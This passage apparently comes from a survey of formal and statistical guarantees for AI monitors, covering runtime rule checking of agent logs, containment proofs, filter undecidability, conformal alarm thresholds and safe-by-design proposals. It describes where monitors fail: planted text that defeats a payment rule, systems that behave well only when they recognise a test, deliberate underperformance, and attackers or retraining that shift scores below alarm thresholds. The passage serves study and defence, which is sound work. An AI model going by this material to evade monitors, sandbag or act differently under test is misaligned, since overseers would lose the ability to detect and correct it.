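A guarantee can also cover the model's outputs instead of the prompts. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a formal bound on the probability that a model produces a harmful output. Such outputs may be too rare to appear in ordinary samples, so the method steers the model towards them during generation. A trained classifier or a human moderator labels the harmful outputs, and the bound is only as reliable as those labels. As with the bounds for voice detectors, a low probability offers limited protection against someone who can keep trying.

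## Formal guarantees claimed for monitors of AI misbehaviour

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several kinds of guarantee for AI monitors. Some are proofs that software will enforce written rules on an AI system's actions, others are limits on a monitor's error rates, and a few are proposals for whole systems that would be safe by design. The strongest guarantees hold even if the AI is trying to cause harm, but they cover only actions that are described in advance and that software can block. The statistical guarantees hold only if future cases resemble past ones, which may stop being true once the monitored system adapts. Two theorems from 2026 also establish limits on what monitors and filters can achieve, however capable they are.

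### What monitors read

Many monitors are language models that judge another model's work. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors. Each read tasks with another model's solutions, sometimes including its reasoning, and had to decide whether each solution contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code or a trick that exploits how the task is scored. The test contained 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with an acceptable solution.

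Most monitors either missed a lot of misbehaviour or raised many false alarms. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 153,581 further examples. It got better at detecting misbehaviour similar to its training data but did not reliably improve on new kinds.

Other monitors read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Others read the action log of an agent, a language model that can use tools to send email, make payments or run code. Action logs suit formal methods best because each entry has a fixed format.

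### Rules checked on a record of actions

Many safety rules concern the order of events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a sales assistant that must not ship a product until payment is confirmed. Its method, TRAC, uses a labelling program to turn each step into simple facts, such as "payment confirmed" or "product shipped". A second program then updates the rule after each step. The rule is permanently satisfied if payment is confirmed first, and permanently broken if the product ships first.

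Some rules never get a final verdict. If every invoice must eventually be paid, an unpaid invoice does not break the rule, because payment could still arrive. TRAC then reports that the rule is neither violated nor satisfied yet.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC's final verdicts are correct "given a perfect labeling function", but the labeller is itself a detector, often a language model, and its labels can be wrong. Although the rule-checking step is simple enough to verify, it will reach the wrong conclusion if, for example, the labeller accepts a false claim that a customer has paid. The proof covers every possible sequence of events, but only for rules that someone has written. It also starts from a record that the agent or an attacker may have partly written. While a rule remains undecided, the operator must choose whether to let the agent continue.

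In tests by Alamdari and colleagues, small language models that only labelled events, while TRAC checked the rules, matched or beat much larger models that judged whole logs. The larger models were less accurate when related events were further apart.

Rules can also connect the details of different actions. In an example from *Soteria* (2026), an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has looked up that same reservation. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces rules of this kind as the model writes its next action, and reports "100% conformance, 0% harm" on several benchmarks. The enforcement is designed to ensure conformance, but the absence of harm is a test result that applies elsewhere only if the written rules cover the harmful actions that occur there.

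In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general-purpose rules, each requiring prior approval for one type of risky action, such as deleting data or making a payment. They applied the rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can take control of an agent. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 runs without an attack (29.3%).

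The problem was in the records, not the checking software. On another collection of 483 attacks, three rule-checking programs, one of them with a machine-checked proof, flagged the same 347. AgentDojo doesn't log approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type, even if someone had approved it. In the banking tasks, where ordinary work includes payments, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

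More specific rules were better at separating attacks from ordinary work, but they relied on details that an attacker could influence. One rule checked where a payee's details came from, and a single planted line of text defeated it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying the check to the recorded lookup that supplied the details. They used old recordings, so they did not test how an agent would respond if the rules began to block its actions.

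### Blocking actions whatever the model requests

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verify the agent framework, the ordinary software that passes a model's requests to the outside world, rather than the model itself. Their proof assumes that the model may request any action the framework recognises, at any time and in any order.

Suppose a framework is meant to limit payments to £100. The verifier must show that no payment above £100 leaves the framework, whatever amount the model requests. Knowing the limit doesn't help the model exceed it, and the proof stays valid if the developer replaces the model. Moon and Varshney proved similar properties for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. They used Dafny, the language Tobler and colleagues used for their certifier for image classifiers.

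Like monotonicity in malware detectors, this guarantee is global. It covers every sequence of requests, so it is much stronger against an adaptive adversary than a certificate that covers only small changes. A refused request has no effect outside the framework, although the agent may then fail at its task.

The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity", meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the verified interface. The proof does not cover faults in the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the framework, which Moon and Varshney recommend containing with a sandbox. They also state that properties "such as truthfulness or non-deception fall outside this scope". For example, a framework can limit who receives an agent's emails but can't ensure that the emails are true, and a £100 payment limit would not stop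 a £50 payment to a fraudster.

### Policies that no filter can enforce exactly

Some policies can't be reduced to a list of forbidden actions. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a filter that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Under the paper's assumption that the language model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether a given text is forbidden.

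One direction of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. For the other direction, suppose that a perfect filter exists and someone wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden:

1. Try prompts and random settings one after another until the model produces the text. This search must end, because the model can produce any text.
2. Check whether the filter blocks the text. The filter is perfect, so its verdict is the answer.

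These steps decide the policy, so if no algorithm can decide it, no perfect filter exists. Every filter then makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of them and make the filter perfect.

A ban on programs that delete a user's files is one such policy. A program might run a calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. A filter that classified every such program correctly could determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

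Amer and colleagues identify several policies that escape the result:

- **Banned phrases.** A simple program can search any text for a fixed list of phrases.
- **Outputs of limited length.** There are finitely many forbidden texts up to a given length, so a complete list of them exists. For an undecidable policy, though, no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every length.
- **Programs with a known time limit.** If a program's text shows how long it can run, a filter can run it and see what it does.
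- **Observable actions.** A monitor that sees every action before it takes effect, and can stop it, can enforce any list of forbidden actions exactly.

Containment verification relies on the last of these. The exception does not apply when the forbidden act is delivering text whose harm depends on its meaning or on what it does when run.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real language models, because these have length limits. The theorem also sets no minimum average error, because for any fixed distribution of outputs, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. It rules out a general guarantee of perfect filtering, but it can't be used to estimate how often a particular guardrail will fail.

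Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict, for every agent that can run programs, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the problem becomes computable but is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow. They also show that agents that are each safe alone can behave unsafely together.

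The title of their paper is broader than these results, which define danger by what a program computes. An observer can't always work that out in advance, but a monitor can still stop specific actions as they happen, as the exception for observable actions shows.

### What a single run can reveal

Some misbehaviour can be detected only by comparing two runs. If a company's chatbot gives a customer a delivery address, the conversation alone may not show whether the address is that customer's or someone else's. Similarly, a model that deliberately underperforms on a test may give the same answers as a weaker model.

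Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor can do when it reads the record of only one run. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of good runs that the monitor approves and the share of bad runs that it blocks. Guessing gives 50%. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of records from good runs and P₁ that of records from bad runs. If A is the set of records that the monitor approves, then

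balanced accuracy = ½[P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that P₀(A) − P₁(A) can take for any set A. Therefore

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of records from good and bad runs is 0.3, no monitor's average accuracy on the two kinds of run can exceed 65%. For example, if 70% of good runs and 40% of bad runs produce an ordinary-looking record, and the rest produce an odd-looking one, the best monitor approves the ordinary-looking records and blocks the others. It is right about 70% of good runs and 60% of bad runs, an average of 65%. A more intelligent monitor can't do better, because the record contains no other information.

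The bound applies to one fixed pair of distributions. A system that can choose how to misbehave may favour bad runs whose records look ordinary, which lowers the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. The limit that Saberi and colleagues proved for deepfake detectors works similarly.

### Nine monitors and a short program

Xu tested nine language models on conversations in which an assistant might have given a user somebody else's data. In the hardest version, the right and wrong values were equally plausible, so the total variation distance (TV) was 0. All nine models scored about 50%, the best possible score.

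In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address, so TV was 1. A program of about 20 lines scored 100% by checking whether the value was on the list for that field. The language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Average accuracy among the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, so much of the shortfall came from not knowing what to check.

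The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do better in the easy version, but they can't do so in the hardest version unless they receive more information.

A second run can supply that information. The overseer repeats the request after changing the other customer's data, and if the assistant's answer changes too, the data has leaked. The table shows average balanced accuracy in the version where one record is uninformative:

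| Information given to the monitor | No comparison rule | With a comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One record | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Records of two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One record and the correct value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the 50.4% case, the monitor had to predict the value from the second run, and its prediction matched the real value only 1.2% of the time. The last row covers six of the nine models.

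Actually running an assistant a second time is also difficult, because it may word its answer differently each time. When monitors compared only the requested field, they caught 99.7% of leaks there but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs. Xu also tried the method on sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses. Accuracy averaged 83.9%, but ranged from 50% to 100% across individual monitors.

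Xu writes that a second run "certifies executions rather than dispositions". A system that recognises the repeated request as a test could behave well during the test and misbehave at other times.

### Alarm thresholds with statistical guarantees

Many monitors produce a score, and the operator has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, choose it with a conformal method, which uses past examples to limit the error rate on the next case. Their monitor scores a conversation's safety at each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. If n is the number of past safe conversations, the method takes the largest λ for which

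(false alarms among the n conversations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept.

With 99 safe conversations and ε = 5%, at most four of them may trigger an alarm. If the next safe conversation is like the other 99, each of the 100 is equally likely to be among the five with the lowest scores, so the new one is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm.

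This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the past and future examples are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Schirmer and colleagues state that the past examples must come "from the same distribution as the deployment data". The 5% is an average over possible sets of past examples, so the rate for a particular set may be higher.

A stricter version limits the error rate with a chosen level of confidence. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how many examples this takes. If the operator sets the threshold at the most suspicious score among m independent safe cases, the chance that the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% is at most 0.95^m. This bound first falls below 5% at m = 59, so limiting the false alarm rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 safe cases.

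Neither calculation limits the number of misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, false alarms stayed within the limits for both collections of harmful conversations. The monitor caught nearly all harmful output when its scores came from a model trained for that collection, but less than 80% when they came from a general-purpose safety filter. They conclude that the quality of the scores limits how well the monitor works.

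Gao's tests of monitors that read activations show how the conditions can fail in practice. On AgentDojo, one monitor had an AUC of 0.92, which suggests it separated safe and unsafe attempts well. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% in two versions of the monitor, which Gao treats as a mismatch between the calibration and test cases. Another set of tests had only 23 independent safe cases. The method needs 29 to set a threshold even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so it did not set one.

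Repeated attempts also make a false alarm more likely. If each attempt at a safe task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one. Gao examined four settings, and none met his conditions for a valid alarm policy.

Similar methods can limit harmful actions directly. *CORA* (2026) describes an agent that operates a phone and carries out an action only if the action's risk score is low enough. "Under the assumption of exchangeability", the expected share of harmful actions it carries out is at most a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, an agent that considers 1,000 actions could carry out ten harmful ones on average. An overall average can also hide a high rate among the most dangerous actions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets separate limits for different kinds of information in a tool request, again assuming exchangeability.

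These guarantees differ from image certificates on the five questions. They cover only random cases drawn from the same population as the examples used to set the monitor's threshold, not a set of changes to an input. Those examples take the place of the input at the centre of an image certificate, and if they are mislabelled, the guarantee limits the wrong errors. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent or exchangeable. If there are too few to set a threshold, the operator must either run the monitor without a guarantee or find another safeguard.

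### When the monitored system adapts

Attackers can break a limit on misses more easily than a limit on false alarms. Ordinary users produce most safe conversations and have no reason to make them look suspicious, but attackers choose the harmful ones. Once attackers find a kind of attack that the monitor scores as safe, they can repeat it, and future attacks will no longer resemble the examples. The phone agent's limit on harmful actions has the same problem.

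The conditions can fail without an attacker too. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns interacting control systems, notes that a conformal guarantee "might become invalid" when designers update its safety margins. The systems then behave differently, so the distribution of their future errors may change. A similar problem could arise if a developer retrains a model to avoid a monitor's alarms but keeps the monitor's old threshold.

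Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves how costly such a change can be. The theorem concerns an attacker who can interfere with a system but does nothing until the system has passed its safety assessment. Suppose that approval allows H further tasks without inspection. Let v be the rate of harmful events under attack, p the rate without an attack, and c the probability that an unattacked system passes the assessment. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least

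H(v − p)c.

With 1,000 later tasks, an attack that raises the rate from 1% to 10%, and a 95% chance of approval, the expected number is about 86. A longer or stricter assessment reduces this number only if it also makes unattacked systems less likely to pass. The assessment's statistics can still be correct, because they describe only the period before approval.

The result depends on approval being permanent. Singh proves a better limit for an operator who keeps recording harmful events and permanently withdraws approval once the evidence is strong enough. The excess over a chosen reference rate then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks. This limit requires trustworthy records of harmful events, so it does not help with harm that nobody notices.

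*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which adjusts a system's caution as results arrive. The method "guarantees long-run risk control without distributional assumptions", so the guarantee holds even if future data differ from past data. But the system must observe its losses to adjust to them, and a good long-run average is of little use if a single failure is catastrophic.

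### Proposals for systems that are safe by design

A more ambitious approach would prove that an AI system's effects on the world are safe. Franco and Gershenson summarise a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a definition of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof. They point out that such methods work only if someone can first specify the danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave.

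In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to demonstrate a version of this idea, in which powerful AI would operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checked mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now shows that the £18 million part of the programme, for a general-purpose workflow, has been cancelled. Ammann writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

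The programme now builds tools for verifying software and other engineered systems. Its plans still include monitoring during use to check whether observations fit the mathematical model of the environment. Ammann calls this an additional layer of defence. She also notes that as verification grows, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail that predicts the probability of harm if the system acts and if it does nothing, and blocks the action if the difference is too large. The guardrail measures this difference in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For example, an action that would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 2% would raise the log-odds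 by about 0.7.

A predictor with harmful goals could deliberately underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training their predictor only to explain a fixed dataset, never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. They prove that, under two main assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The first is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, because they would have to make many coordinated errors. The second is that training does not steer towards them.

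The proof by Bengio and colleagues therefore concerns how the predictor is produced and does not guarantee that any particular prediction is correct. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. They measure safety against the best prediction the available data supports, which may itself miss a danger. An agent that searched for actions whose harm the predictor underestimated would be exploiting the errors that the proof excludes.

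The design also needs a program that separates facts from mere claims in the training data. Bengio and colleagues specify what that program must do but don't supply one. When the guardrail blocks an answer, the system returns "no prediction" and can switch to a safe fallback, which the operator would have to provide.
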